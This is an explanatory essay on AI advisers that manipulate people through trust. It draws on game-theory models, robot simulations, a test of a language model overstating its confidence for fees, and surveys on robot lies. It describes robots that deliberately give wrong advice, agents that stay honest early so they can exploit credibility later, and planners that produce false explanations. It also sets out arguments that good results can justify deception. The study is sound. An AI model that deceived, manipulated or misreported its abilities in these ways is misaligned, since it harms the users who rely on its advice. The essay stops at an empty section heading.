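# AI advisers that exploit trust: why a goal can favour misleading advice, whether it is ever right, and how to prevent it

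## What it means for an AI adviser to exploit trust

An AI adviser recommends a course of action to a person, who then makes the final choice. Examples include a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages and a robot that scouts a building and tells a soldier what to expect inside. People normally want such a system to report what its evidence supports. But a system built to achieve a goal may get closer to it by choosing advice for its effect on the listener, which depends on how much the listener trusts the system. An adviser that does this exploits the listener's trust, or sometimes their distrust, which can be just as useful. Researchers in robotics and game theory have modelled the problem, and philosophers were debating the ethics of lying and manipulation long before computers existed.

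### A robot that recommends the worse option

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot and a human searching a town for threats. At each site, the robot goes in first, scans, and advises the human whether to wear protective gear. The gear is heavy and wastes time, but without it a threat will injure the human. They share the goal of finishing quickly with as little injury as possible. Under the paper's weights for time and health, the team loses 61 points at a dangerous site if the human wears the gear and 110 if not. At a safe site, it loses 50 points with the gear and 6 without.

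Suppose the scan indicates a 90% chance of a threat. The expected cost is then about 60 points with the gear and about 100 without, so wearing the gear is better. Suppose also that the human has little trust in the robot, and follows its recommendation one time in three but otherwise does the opposite. If the robot recommends the gear, the human wears it one time in three, and the expected cost is about 86. If the robot recommends going in without it, the human wears it two times in three, and the expected cost falls to about 73. A robot that minimises expected cost will therefore advise the human to go in without the gear, even though it has assessed the site correctly and shares the human's goal.

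The result depends on the human doing the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. Guo and colleagues also modelled a human who responds to low trust by ignoring the robot and relying on an earlier intelligence report. With that human, honest advice is always the better choice, because recommending the gear can only raise the chance that the human wears it. No people took part in the simulations, and although psychologists have reported reverse psychology between humans, that does not show how often people respond to a machine's advice this way. The case does show that sharing a goal with the human is not enough to make an adviser honest.

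### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and exposed to loss. Reliance is what the person does, whether that is following the advice, ignoring it or reversing it. Trust and reliance can easily differ, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but lacks the time to switch it on.

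The distinction matters here because the partner trusts the robot very little, yet the robot has a lot of influence over what the partner does. An adviser can exploit someone's attitude as long as it can predict how that attitude will affect their behaviour.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See describe cases of misuse, which comes from too much trust, and disuse, which comes from too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

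That picture assumes that the system's reliability stays fixed while the person's trust moves towards or away from it. The assumption fails when an adviser adapts its advice to the person's trust. The robot gives good recommendations to a partner who trusts it and bad ones to a partner who does not, so the distrustful partner has good reason to stay distrustful. Their trust matches the advice they get but is far too low for the quality of the scanner behind it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind, separates trust in a system's competence from trust that the system and its developers have the right commitments towards the user. A person can be right about an adviser's competence and still be open to exploitation if they are wrong about what it uses that competence for.

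### Objective, policy and planning

The robot's objective, or reward, is what its designers build or train it to maximise. Here, that means losing as few points as possible over the whole mission. A policy is a rule that gives a recommendation for every situation. One honest policy is to recommend the gear whenever the chance of a threat is above about 47%, the point at which using the gear and going without it have the same expected loss. For a single site and a contrary partner, the highest-scoring policy gives the same advice as the honest one when trust is above one half and the opposite advice when trust is below it.

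Planning is the search for the best policy. The robot predicts what will follow from each possible recommendation and chooses the one with the best expected total. In trust-aware planning, those predictions include the person's trust and how the advice will change it. The designers specify a goal and a model of the person, but nobody instructs the robot to mislead. It reverses its advice when it calculates that doing so will give the best expected total.

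### Lying, misleading, manipulating and forcing

A fitness assistant, an example from Gabriel and colleagues, can illustrate several kinds of influence that need separate names. Rational persuasion works by giving reasons. For example, the assistant points out that regular exercise is good for the heart, and the user weighs that and decides whether to exercise.

The traditional definition of lying, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. If the assistant tells a user with a bad knee that its running plan carries no risk, while its own records show many injuries, it is lying (supposing for the moment that software can believe and intend things). The assistant could also mislead the user without saying anything false, by answering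 that thousands of people have completed the plan and leaving out that most of those with knee trouble gave up. Philosophers call this a palter. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

Deception means causing or sustaining a false belief in someone. It includes both lying and paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. It can also happen without a statement, as when a person packs a suitcase to suggest a trip or keeps silent. Many philosophers add that the deceiver must intend the false belief, while others allow deception by accident. This disagreement is important for software, and the working definition here leaves it open.

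Coercion leaves the person no acceptable alternative. An assistant would be coercing a user if it threatened to send their weight record to their employer unless they finished the week's runs. Manipulation is harder to define. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a pop-up that urges the user to keep working out to be "date ready". It gives no reason to exercise more today and plays on worries about appearance.

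Philosophers do not agree on what makes such influence manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as trickery, pressure or a way of bypassing reason, and a minority doubt that any definition will fit all cases. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds that manipulation pervades ordinary life and is still not well understood. The working definition here is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. This definition deliberately leaves open whether manipulation is wrong, because including wrongness would mean assuming, without argument, that the robot acts wrongly when it manipulates.

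By this definition the robot manipulates its partner, because it exploits the habit of doing the reverse of whatever a distrusted source recommends. But it does not lie under the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to intend that the hearer believe the false statement. The robot's plan works only if the partner disbelieves it. The theologian Augustine discusses the same puzzle in *On Lying*. A man knows that robbers are waiting on a certain road, and a traveller he cares about does not trust him, so he says the road is safe so that the traveller will avoid it. Augustine also describes the opposite case, in which a man deceives by telling the truth because he expects to be disbelieved. A shopping assistant could do the same to a suspicious customer by truthfully praising a product to steer the customer away from it.

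It is less clear whether the robot deceives the partner. The partner who puts on the gear has no false belief about the danger. If the partner has a false belief, it is that the robot is reporting the result of a poor scan, when the robot actually made a good scan and reported the opposite of what it found.

### Whose goal the adviser serves

The ethical arguments depend heavily on whose goal the advice serves. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a test of honesty in language models, expresses the difference between the adviser's goal and the listener's as a bias, b. The adviser sees a true state, a number ω, and sends a message to the listener, who picks an action a. The listener's payoff is −(a − ω)², which is highest when the action matches the truth. The adviser's payoff is −(a − ω − b)². If ω is 0.5 and b is 0.2, the listener does best by choosing 0.5, but the adviser does best by persuading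 the listener to choose 0.7, which lowers the listener's payoff by 0.04.

When b is zero, the adviser shares the person's goal, as the robot does. This is the most favourable case for misleading advice, though "shares" overstates the match. The robot has the goal that its designers wrote down, including their choice of how to weigh minutes against injuries. A partner who would weigh the two differently, or who also cares about hearing the truth, has a goal that the points do not capture.

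A paternalistic adviser acts for the person's own good, but against their wishes. More patients agree to an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A medical adviser that rates the operation as best for a reluctant patient could choose the first wording only because it makes the patient more likely to agree. Here, the bias b is the gap between what the patient wants and what is good for the patient according to the adviser's objective.

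Finally, an adviser may serve someone else, often its operator, the company that deploys it and can instruct it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that reports how confident it is of completing a task. The user uses that report to decide whether to hand over the task for a fee, which the agent earns even if it fails. The researchers put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true probability of success, so it could not exaggerate out of ignorance. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This figure describes a model under that particular incentive, and is not an estimate of how often ordinary chatbots overstate their abilities.

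### Steering trust and using it

An adviser uses trust when it takes the person's current attitude as given and picks the advice that will produce the reaction it aims for. It steers trust when it picks advice partly to change that attitude for later.

Guo and colleagues represent a partner's trust in the robot as the share of good experiences in a running total. A partner with 50 good experiences out of 150 has a trust of 0.33. A recommendation that turns out right adds 10 good experiences and raises trust to about 0.38, while one that turns out wrong adds 20 bad ones and lowers it to about 0.29. A contrary partner does the opposite of advice they distrust, so the robot can direct one who reverses nine recommendations in ten as easily as one who follows nine in ten. Trust of one half is the least useful to the robot, because the partner is then equally likely to follow or reverse its advice.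 Since failures move trust further than successes do, the robot can gain by giving bad advice to lower trust when it is near one half. At the last site there is no later advice to prepare for, so the robot has no reason to change the partner's trust and uses whatever distrust is already there.

An adviser can also steer a user's trust upwards by telling the truth. In the two-round version of the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, an agent that seeks fees may truthfully admit in the first round that it will probably fail, in order to gain trust it can exploit in the second. It loses the first fee. But if the user expects a dishonest agent always to claim high confidence, she concludes that this one is honest and gives it the next task when it claims to be confident. The agent has no reputation left to protect in the final round, so it claims high confidence however likely it is to fail.

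An adviser can try to change someone's trust without exploiting it. Mirsky and colleagues hold that the proper aim is appropriate reliance rather than the greatest possible acceptance, and an adviser may rightly reduce trust it has not earned. A medical chatbot that warns users of its frequent errors about drug interactions lowers their trust by giving them evidence about its reliability, whereas the robot does so by giving its partner a false sample of its ability.

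### Three views of misleading advice

Three ethical views compete over such cases. One holds that misleading advice is justified when its results, counted in full, are better than those of honest advice. Another holds that manipulation wrongs a person by going around their judgement, even if they end up better off. The last compares the adviser to a trustee or a lawyer and holds that it owes loyalty to whoever relies on it, a duty that the law calls fiduciary. The disagreement between them comes down to a handful of questions:

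- Can a benefit to the person make up for advice that contradicts the adviser's own evidence, and does the later loss of trust count against that benefit?
- Would it make a difference if the person had agreed beforehand to an adviser that sometimes misleads, or approved of it afterwards?
- Is using distrust that already exists as bad as creating it?
- Can a system manipulate anyone if it has no intentions, and who is responsible if it does?
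- Does it protect people to tell them that an adviser has other interests, or that it may be steering them?

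## How planning towards a goal leads an adviser to steer trust

Whether a planning adviser gains by misleading people depends on how they respond to advice and how closely their goals match the adviser's. The reconnaissance robot is an extreme case because it shares its partner's goal and still recommends the wrong thing. Its calculation is simple enough to follow in full. Other models, including some much older ones from economics, show what changes when the listener is less contrary or the adviser has a goal of its own.

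### The reconnaissance robot's choice

In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, the team searches 15 sites. The intelligence report gives both partners a rough estimate of the danger at each site, and the robot then gets a better estimate from its scan. A recommendation counts as a success if it fits what the human finds inside and as a failure otherwise, whether or not the human followed it.

Trust is again the share of good experiences, a/(a + b), where each success adds 10 to a and each failure adds 20 to b. Failures add more because they tend to affect people's trust in a machine more than successes do.

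In both of the paper's models of the human, the chance that the human follows a recommendation equals their trust in the robot, so a human with trust of 0.3 follows three recommendations in ten on average. When they don't follow the recommendation, the human in the disuse model decides from the intelligence report, while the human in the reverse psychology model does the opposite of what the robot recommended.

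The human's loss at a site, in points, is the health lost plus 0.2 times the time taken. For example, entering a dangerous site without gear takes 100 units of health and 50 of time, a loss of 110 points. When the scan gives a 0.9 chance of a threat, the exact expected losses are 59.9 points with gear and 99.6 without, so gear saves 39.7 points on average.

The table shows what each recommendation leads to when trust is 0.3. In the disuse row, the intelligence report is less alarming than the scan, and a human deciding alone would wear the gear with probability 0.6.

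| How the human treats distrusted advice | Expected cost of honest advice ("wear the gear") | Expected cost of false advice ("go without") |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | 0.3 × 59.9 + 0.7 × 99.6 = 87.7 | 0.7 × 59.9 + 0.3 × 99.6 = 71.8 |
| Ignores it | 0.72 × 59.9 + 0.28 × 99.6 = 71.0 | 0.42 × 59.9 + 0.58 × 99.6 = 82.9 |

With a contrary human whose trust is t, false advice is better than honest advice by (1 − 2t) × 39.7 points, so it has the advantage whenever trust is below one half. If the human instead ignores distrusted advice, a false recommendation misleads them when they follow it and does nothing useful when they don't. Honest advice is then better by t × 39.7 points, an advantage that shrinks as trust falls but never turns negative.

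### Why the plan can include losing trust

In that example, the robot only uses distrust that already exists. Over a longer mission, it can also gain by creating distrust. If a contrary partner has had 100 good experiences and 100 bad ones, trust is exactly one half, so honest and false advice have the same expected cost at the current site but different effects on trust. A success would raise trust to 110/210, or 0.524, and a failure would lower it to 100/220, or 0.455.

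With trust at 0.524, honest advice at the next site would produce the right choice 52.4% of the time. With trust at 0.455, the partner reverses 54.5% of recommendations, so false advice would produce the right choice 54.5% of the time. A failure therefore leaves the robot with slightly more control than a success. When the chance of a threat is 0.9, recommending no gear will fail nine times in ten. If the next site is equally dangerous, that recommendation saves about 0.7 points there and loses none now.

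Guo and colleagues found that the robot's best policy includes false advice even when trust is slightly above one half. This advice makes the result at the current site somewhat worse but gives the robot more control later. Once trust is below one half, false advice lowers trust further, which makes later false advice work better.

The way trust is scored also puts honesty at a disadvantage over the whole mission. The chance of a threat at each site is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the outcome at many sites is hard to predict. Even if a robot knew each chance exactly and always gave honest advice, its recommendations would match the outcome only about three times in four. Each site would add 7.5 to the good total on average and 5 to the bad one, and trust would drift towards 0.6. A robot that always gave the opposite advice would add 2.5 and 15, and trust would drift towards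 0.14. In the long run, a contrary partner would make the right choice about 60% of the time with the honest robot and about 86% of the time with the dishonest one.

Guo and colleagues ran the whole mission 10,000 times under each set of conditions. With a contrary partner and an accurate scanner, teams lost an average of 798 points when trust began at 0.67 and 768 when it began at 0.33. The researchers also tested what happens when the robot plans for the wrong kind of partner. The next table gives the average loss when trust begins at 0.33.

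| The robot plans for a partner who | Points lost if the partner does the opposite of distrusted advice | Points lost if the partner ignores distrusted advice |
|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | 768 | 809 |
| ignores it | 878 | 711 |

Planning to mislead saves 110 points if the partner is contrary but loses 98 if the partner merely ignores the robot. For a designer choosing between the two plans, misleading has the better expected result only if there is at least a nearly even chance that the partner is contrary, so occasional reverse psychology would not be enough. Trust also ends up much lower on average under the misleading plan (0.22) than under the honest one (0.48).

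These numbers depend on the researchers' model of a human, whose trust responds only to success and failure. The model doesn't include any suspicion about why the advice is so poor when the scanner is accurate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it captures the robot's ability but leaves out its benevolence and integrity, so a modelled partner who discovered the trick would react as if the robot had made an ordinary mistake. They expect manipulation to do lasting damage, for example by leading people to stop using the robot, but the planner can't predict that damage, so its plans don't account for it. Their remedy is to add a reward for gaining trust.

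### Exaggerating to someone who discounts advice

Contrary listeners may be rare, but psychologists have often found that people move their opinions only part of the way towards advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) show in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* that this partial movement is enough to give an adviser that aims at the truth a reason to misreport it, if the advice is a number the adviser can adjust.

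Suppose a manager expects 40 applications for a scheme, but the adviser knows there will be 60. The manager gives her own estimate and the advice equal weight. If the adviser reports 60, she will settle on 50. If it reports 80, she will settle on 60, the correct number. In general, to bring a person to a target, the adviser has to overshoot it by the gap between the target and her starting estimate, divided by the weight she gives the advice relative to her own estimate. If the manager gave the advice half as much weight as her own estimate, the adviser would have to report 100.

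The paper is mainly about a person who may also consult her own AI assistant. The adviser can often predict the assistant's answer, because it can ask the same tool. If the assistant would answer 50, and the manager would average all three numbers, the adviser would have to report 90 to bring her to 60. The adviser usually does not know whether she will consult the assistant, so its best report lies between 80 and 90. She will then end up somewhat above 60 if she does not consult the assistant and somewhat below 60 if she does.

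Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online experiment in which 69 people forecast figures for a city's services. Participants made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final one. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they still gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight in their final one. The researchers tried a simple rule that shifted one system's recommendation to offset the other's error. Final forecasts were more accurate on average than with unadjusted advice, although some error remained. The experiment is better evidence that misreporting can help people than a simulation is, because real participants made the forecasts.

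The theory assumes that the person takes the adviser's number as a sincere estimate. If the manager learned that the adviser overshoots, she would discount its number further, and it would have to overshoot by more. The same could happen if she saw the result, because an adviser that reported 80 when the answer was 60 looks inaccurate, and she might trust it less next time. The model covers only a single recommendation, so it leaves out this effect. The formula applies equally well to an adviser with other aims, because its target can be the truth or whatever figure suits the operator.

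### The robot that brings one plate

The reconnaissance robot has the same goal as its partner. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) study robots whose goals only partly overlap with the person's. These robots act rather than give advice, but their actions mislead in the same way, because the person draws conclusions from them.

In the main example, a person and a robot set a table over two turns. On each turn, only one of them can carry plates, up to a maximum of two. At the end, each gains a point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Whoever carries plates loses points equal to θ times the square of the number carried, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both values, but the person knows only her own.

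If the person knew that the robot found carrying easy, she would leave the work to it. The robot would bring two plates on each turn, and with four plates on the table it would score 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4, while she would score 4. Suppose instead that the robot brings one plate on the first turn and then stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates herself. With three plates on the table, the robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and she scores 3 − 1 = 2. Compared with the first case, the robot gains 0.4 points and the person loses 2.

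Her conclusion is reasonable if the robot is not trying to influence her. For such a robot, a second plate adds one point and 3θ of cost, so it would bring two plates whenever θ was below 1/3. A single plate therefore suggests that θ is higher than that. If she initially thought all values from 0 to 1.5 were equally likely, her estimate after seeing one plate is 2/3. Losey and Sadigh call this person trusting, in a narrower sense than Lee and See's. They mean that she does not suspect the robot of choosing its actions for their effect on her.

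A fully rational person does consider that possibility. She can work out that the robot earns 3 − θ if it brings one plate and stops, and 4 − 8θ if it does all the work, so the trick pays off for any robot with θ above 1/7. After seeing one plate, she therefore estimates θ at 4/7 rather than 2/3. This is still above 1/3, so she too takes over. Suspicion alone does not protect her, because more than three quarters of the robots that would bring one plate have a θ above 1/3, and she cannot tell that this one is an exception.

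Knowing something about the robot beforehand helps the person a great deal. Losey and Sadigh repeated the calculation for a person who starts out fairly sure that the robot's θ is low. If she is rational, seeing one plate raises her estimate to only 0.22, so she does not take over. The robot then has nothing to gain from the trick and brings all four plates. A trusting person with the same starting belief raises her estimate to 0.43 and takes over the carrying, because she has ruled out in advance that the robot might be tricking her.

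Steering trust can also benefit the person. In another simulation, a person and a robot push a table to a target position. The robot's best plan was to start by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that it gave little priority to reaching the target and led her to take over. On average, both did better than when the robot pushed straight towards the target. The plan could backfire when the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, because the robot's effort was then wasted.

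Losey and Sadigh tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a pendulum on a moving cart while a virtual robot also applied forces to it. In five trials the robot helped. In the other five it began by unbalancing the pendulum, so that the volunteer would take over. Volunteers worked significantly more in those trials, and the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less of the time. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright, they gave the helpful robot an average of 5.60 and the other robot 3.45. They felt they understood both robots about equally well.

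The researchers conclude that the robot misled its users about its goal, since it did aim to keep the pendulum upright. But the survey item also covered whether the robot had a different objective from the user's. In a sense it did, because the task also rewarded it for making the user do more of the work, so the volunteers were partly right. The robot also followed a fixed rule based on the theory rather than planning its actions. A few people changed their behaviour in response to a misleading action over a handful of short trials, but the results do not show how long such a trick would last.

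Losey and Sadigh suggest that the method could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient passive. This use would be paternalistic, since the robot would mislead patients about its willingness to help so that they exercise. The plate-carrying robot is more like an adviser that serves its operator, because the person it misleads has to do the work it avoids.

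### Why biased advice becomes vague

Economists have long studied advice from someone with a goal of their own. Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Only the adviser knows the truth. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and nothing outside the conversation backs it up, which economists call cheap talk. Each side knows exactly how far their interests differ and responds as well as possible to the other.

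Suppose the truth ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the adviser's bias is 0.1, so the action that best serves its goal is 0.1 above the one that best suits the listener. For example, the listener might be choosing how much to spend on a project, and the adviser's goal might favour spending a little more. If the listener believed exact reports, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. The listener, who knows the bias, would then subtract 0.1, which would give the adviser a reason to add more, so no system of exact reports is stable.

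A vaguer message can. Suppose the adviser reports only whether ω is low or high, with the border between them at x. On hearing "low", the listener chooses the middle of the lower range, x/2. On hearing "high", the listener chooses (1 + x)/2. For the adviser to have no reason to cheat, the two messages must suit it equally well when the truth lies exactly on the border. Its preferred action there is x + 0.1, which must fall halfway between the listener's two responses:

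(1 + 2x)/4 = x + 0.1, so x = 0.3.

The listener chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If ω is 0.2, the adviser would like an action of 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, it truthfully reports "low". It would prefer to exaggerate slightly, but it can only exaggerate by reporting "high", which would raise the action too far.

An adviser with a bias of 0.1 can usefully choose between at most two messages. With a bias of 0.01 the maximum is seven, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the adviser can tell the listener nothing useful. Each message's range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so an adviser who favours high numbers gives the least precise advice when the number is high. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist and supplied a correct proof.

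The bias hurts the adviser too. Each side's loss is the average squared distance between the action taken and the action that side would like. With two messages, the listener's loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without any advice, and the adviser's is 0.041. If the adviser could bind itself to report the exact truth, the listener's loss would fall to zero and the adviser's to 0.01. But in this model the adviser cannot make a promise that the listener has reason to believe.

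Nobody in the model is misled on average, because the listener knows the adviser's bias and what each message means. The listener loses information but does not acquire false beliefs. The model therefore suits a paternalistic adviser or one that serves its operator, as long as the user understands its aims. It also suggests that an adviser can exploit trust only if the listener does not know its aims or does not fully allow for them.

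*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, explains that no message can inform the listener if the adviser prefers the same action whatever the truth is. A job applicant who wants the highest possible wage will always claim to be talented, so an employer learns nothing from the claim. A shopping assistant that earns a commission on every sale is in the same position. The survey also describes an equilibrium that always exists, even when both sides have identical goals, in which the adviser's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither has a reason to change, because informing someone who is not listening achieves nothing.

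Messages in these models also mean only what the two sides use them to mean. If the reconnaissance robot always recommended the opposite of what it believed, and its partner always did the opposite of the advice, "go without" would be their code for "wear the gear". The partner would do as well as with an honest robot. The partner whom Guo and colleagues simulated does worse because the two have not agreed on such a code and the partner reverses the advice only some of the time.

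*Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight language models as advisers, telling them the true number, their bias and how their payoff depended on the listener's action. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, and rarely gave the vague ranges that the theory predicts. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or told them to maximise their payoff. When the instructions also stated how many ranges the theory allows, the models built for step-by-step reasoning gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. Those models could therefore use the strategy, but did not do so unless prompted.

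A listener who knows the bias can subtract it from such a report and recover the exact truth, so the adviser gains nothing, but one who takes the number at face value will choose the action the adviser wants. The harm from this kind of exaggeration therefore depends on what the listener knows about the adviser's interests, and most users of a commercial chatbot know very little about those interests.

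### Saving credibility for when it matters

People are often unsure whose side an adviser is on, and they judge it by its record. Sobel (1985) analyses this situation in *A Theory of Credibility*, where an adviser can show that it is reliable only through what it does. Giving accurate and useful information builds its reputation, so even an adviser with opposed interests has a reason to be truthful until the stakes are high enough to make that reputation worth giving up.

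A two-round version shows how this works. In each round, a person chooses between two options, guided only by the adviser. She wins the stake if she chooses correctly and loses it otherwise, then learns whether the advice was true. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is on her side and always truthful, and a 40% chance that it gains whatever she loses.

Suppose the first stake is 10 and the second is 100. An opposed adviser that lies immediately gains 10, but the person it advises then knows it is opposed to her and will not rely on it again. If it tells the truth in the first round, it loses 10, but she relies on it again in the second, where it lies and gains 100, for a total of 90. Telling the truth first gains the adviser more than lying immediately whenever the second stake is more than twice the first. If the stakes were 10 and 15, it would do better to lie immediately.

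The person makes no mistake in this example. Both kinds of adviser tell the truth when little is at stake, so a true answer in the first round is no evidence of good intentions, and her trust remains at 60%. At that level, following the advice in the second round is still worthwhile, although she knows she has a 40% chance of losing 100. An accurate record on small matters can therefore be very weak evidence of how an adviser will behave when more is at stake.

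A record can raise her trust only if some opposed advisers reveal themselves early. If she began with trust of 40%, she would not stake 100 on the adviser's word. In the equilibrium of this game, an opposed adviser tells the truth two times in three in the first round. A true answer then raises her trust to 50%, where she is indifferent between following the advice and ignoring it. She follows it just often enough to make up for what an opposed adviser loses by being honest early.

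This is the clearest model of an adviser that serves someone else and hides the fact. It assumes that the person finds out after each round whether the advice was true. If the advice is about a pension or a mild illness, she may not find out for years, or ever, and an opposed adviser then has little to gain from early honesty. The model also assumes that the adviser is purely hostile. The fee-seeking agent studied by Arghal and colleagues has a milder conflict with its user, but it too can gain by giving up an early fee to build credibility that it exploits in the final round.

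An adviser may also want credibility for its own sake. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models chatbots that seek only the user's approval, similar to language models that companies train on users' ratings, and finds that a well-informed one will still tell the truth in equilibrium. In Sobel's model, by contrast, the adviser is tempted to mislead because of what it can do with trust after gaining it.

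*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a seller who reports on product quality, and it assumes a similar pattern. Under one of its rules, the chance that the seller passes off a poor product as good is the buyer's trust divided by a caution factor of at least 1. With a factor of 2, the seller misreports 40% of poor products when trust is 0.8, and 10% when it is 0.2. The researchers chose this rule as a plausible way to manage a reputation and did not derive it as the seller's best plan.

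A seller like this is most honest with people who distrust it, whereas the reconnaissance robot misleads those people and is honest with people who trust it. Tests on only new and wary users could therefore miss an adviser that lies to people who trust it, and tests on only trusting users could miss one that behaves like the robot.

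## The view that good results can justify misleading advice

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. By that standard, the reconnaissance robot does nothing wrong when it tells its contrary partner to go in without gear, as long as the partner is better off once every cost is counted, including any later loss of trust. Most consequentialists value honesty highly because people make better decisions when they can believe what they hear. But they value it for its benefits to people, so a false statement that benefits people more can be the right one.

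The case for misleading advice is most persuasive in an emergency. Human rescuers sometimes hide how badly someone is hurt, because a victim who panics is harder to save. Time is also short, and a false sentence that gets someone to the right exit may help more than a true explanation that takes five minutes. Human bias is another reason, and it also applies outside emergencies. If people reliably give good advice too little weight, an accurate report will leave them with an inaccurate belief. In the experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, people's final forecasts became more accurate when the researchers deliberately shifted a recommendation.

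Defenders can also point to everyday white lies. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, give the example of someone who praises a depressed friend's new haircut. The speaker breaks the usual rule against lying to follow one that matters more at that moment, which is to support the friend. Defenders can argue that if kindness excuses the person, it should also excuse a machine that says the same thing for the same purpose.

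### Three ways to mislead a teammate

The computer scientists Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe how a robot in a rescue team could come to mislead its teammate, in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) and a revised version, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019). The robot needs only a model of what its teammate believes and a task that goes better if those beliefs change, not malice or a badly specified goal. Their examples come, with slight changes, from planning software that Chakraborti had helped to develop. They ask whether misleading a teammate in this way is acceptable, but do not claim to settle the question.

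In all three examples, two teammates are searching one floor of a building after an earthquake and can exchange only short messages. In the first, which the researchers call belief shaping, one teammate wants the other to search the right-hand side, so it falsely reports that an area has already been searched and is clear. The other teammate then heads right without any discussion of who should go where.

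The next example is a false explanation. One teammate is taking a long detour because rubble blocks the direct route in several places, and the other, who has only the old map, asks why. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) describes how a planner answers such questions. The planner compares its own map with its estimate of the person's map, then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's map that would make its plan look best. Normally every correction has to match the planner's own map. If a programmer removes that restriction, the search can return a shorter, false explanation. Here an honest answer has to list every pile of rubble, but the false claim that a single door is blocked explains the whole detour. Kambhampati also mentions a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make them eat healthily.

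In the last example, neither teammate sends a message. One needs to get through a locked door but has no key, so it blocks the path of the other, which has one. The teammate with the key then has to take a longer route through the locked door, without ever learning why, and the first follows it through.

### What people say about such lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati put these scenarios to 147 people recruited online. Of these, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. Everyone rated on a five-point scale whether the conduct was fine, then rated it again assuming the teammate would probably find out from a replay.

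People were split for and against belief shaping, with little difference between the three groups, and the prospect of being found out changed little. They were more accepting of the false explanation, and about 60% approved when the teammate who received it was a robot. Once they learned that the teammate would find out, approval disappeared except when that teammate was a robot. Opinions on blocking the path were mixed when both teammates were human. They were more favourable when a robot did it to a human, and about 60% approved when a human did it to a robot. Discovery lowered support for blocking the path too, but the order of the groups stayed the same.

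Across all the scenarios, people judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so. The share of favourable answers was about ten percentage points higher when a robot was the one being misled. The researchers conclude that the public is positive towards lying for the greater good, at least when the lie is unlikely to be discovered. For an AI adviser, though, the relevant answers are those about a robot misleading a human, and the extra tolerance was for misleading a robot.

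Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people to each judge one of three stories. In one, a care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. In another, a cleaning robot in a rented holiday house secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot working in a shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, and a worker tells it to stop and fetches a colleague to take over.

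| Story | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Gave a justification of a common type | Said it could not be justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 22.7 | 62.4 | 98 of 169 | 10 |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 38 of 161 | 58 |
| False complaint of soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 45 of 166 | 38 |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the complaint of soreness, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. Most of those who justified the lie to Maria said it prevented harm or spared her feelings. This fits the consequentialist view, since people seem to weigh a deception's purpose as well as how deceptive it is. But each type of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories also differed in their setting and in who gained. Opinions of the lie to Maria also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points. Rosero told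 Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, that such surveys provide a baseline that experiments with real interactions could confirm or contradict.

Neither survey can show that a lie is permissible, because a majority can approve of something wrong. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also built the benefit into the statements they asked people to rate, which were that giving the untrue information was fine because it improved the team's performance or explained the plan more effectively. They used the same wording in the question about the blocked path, although nobody in that scenario says anything untrue.

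A defender can accept all this and still find the surveys useful. If resentment is one of the harms of deception, surveys help to measure it, and the answers about Maria suggest that this harm is sometimes small. But approval dropped when the teammate would find out, which counts against the practice because it suggests that many of those who approved expected the person deceived to object.

### Deception for the user's benefit

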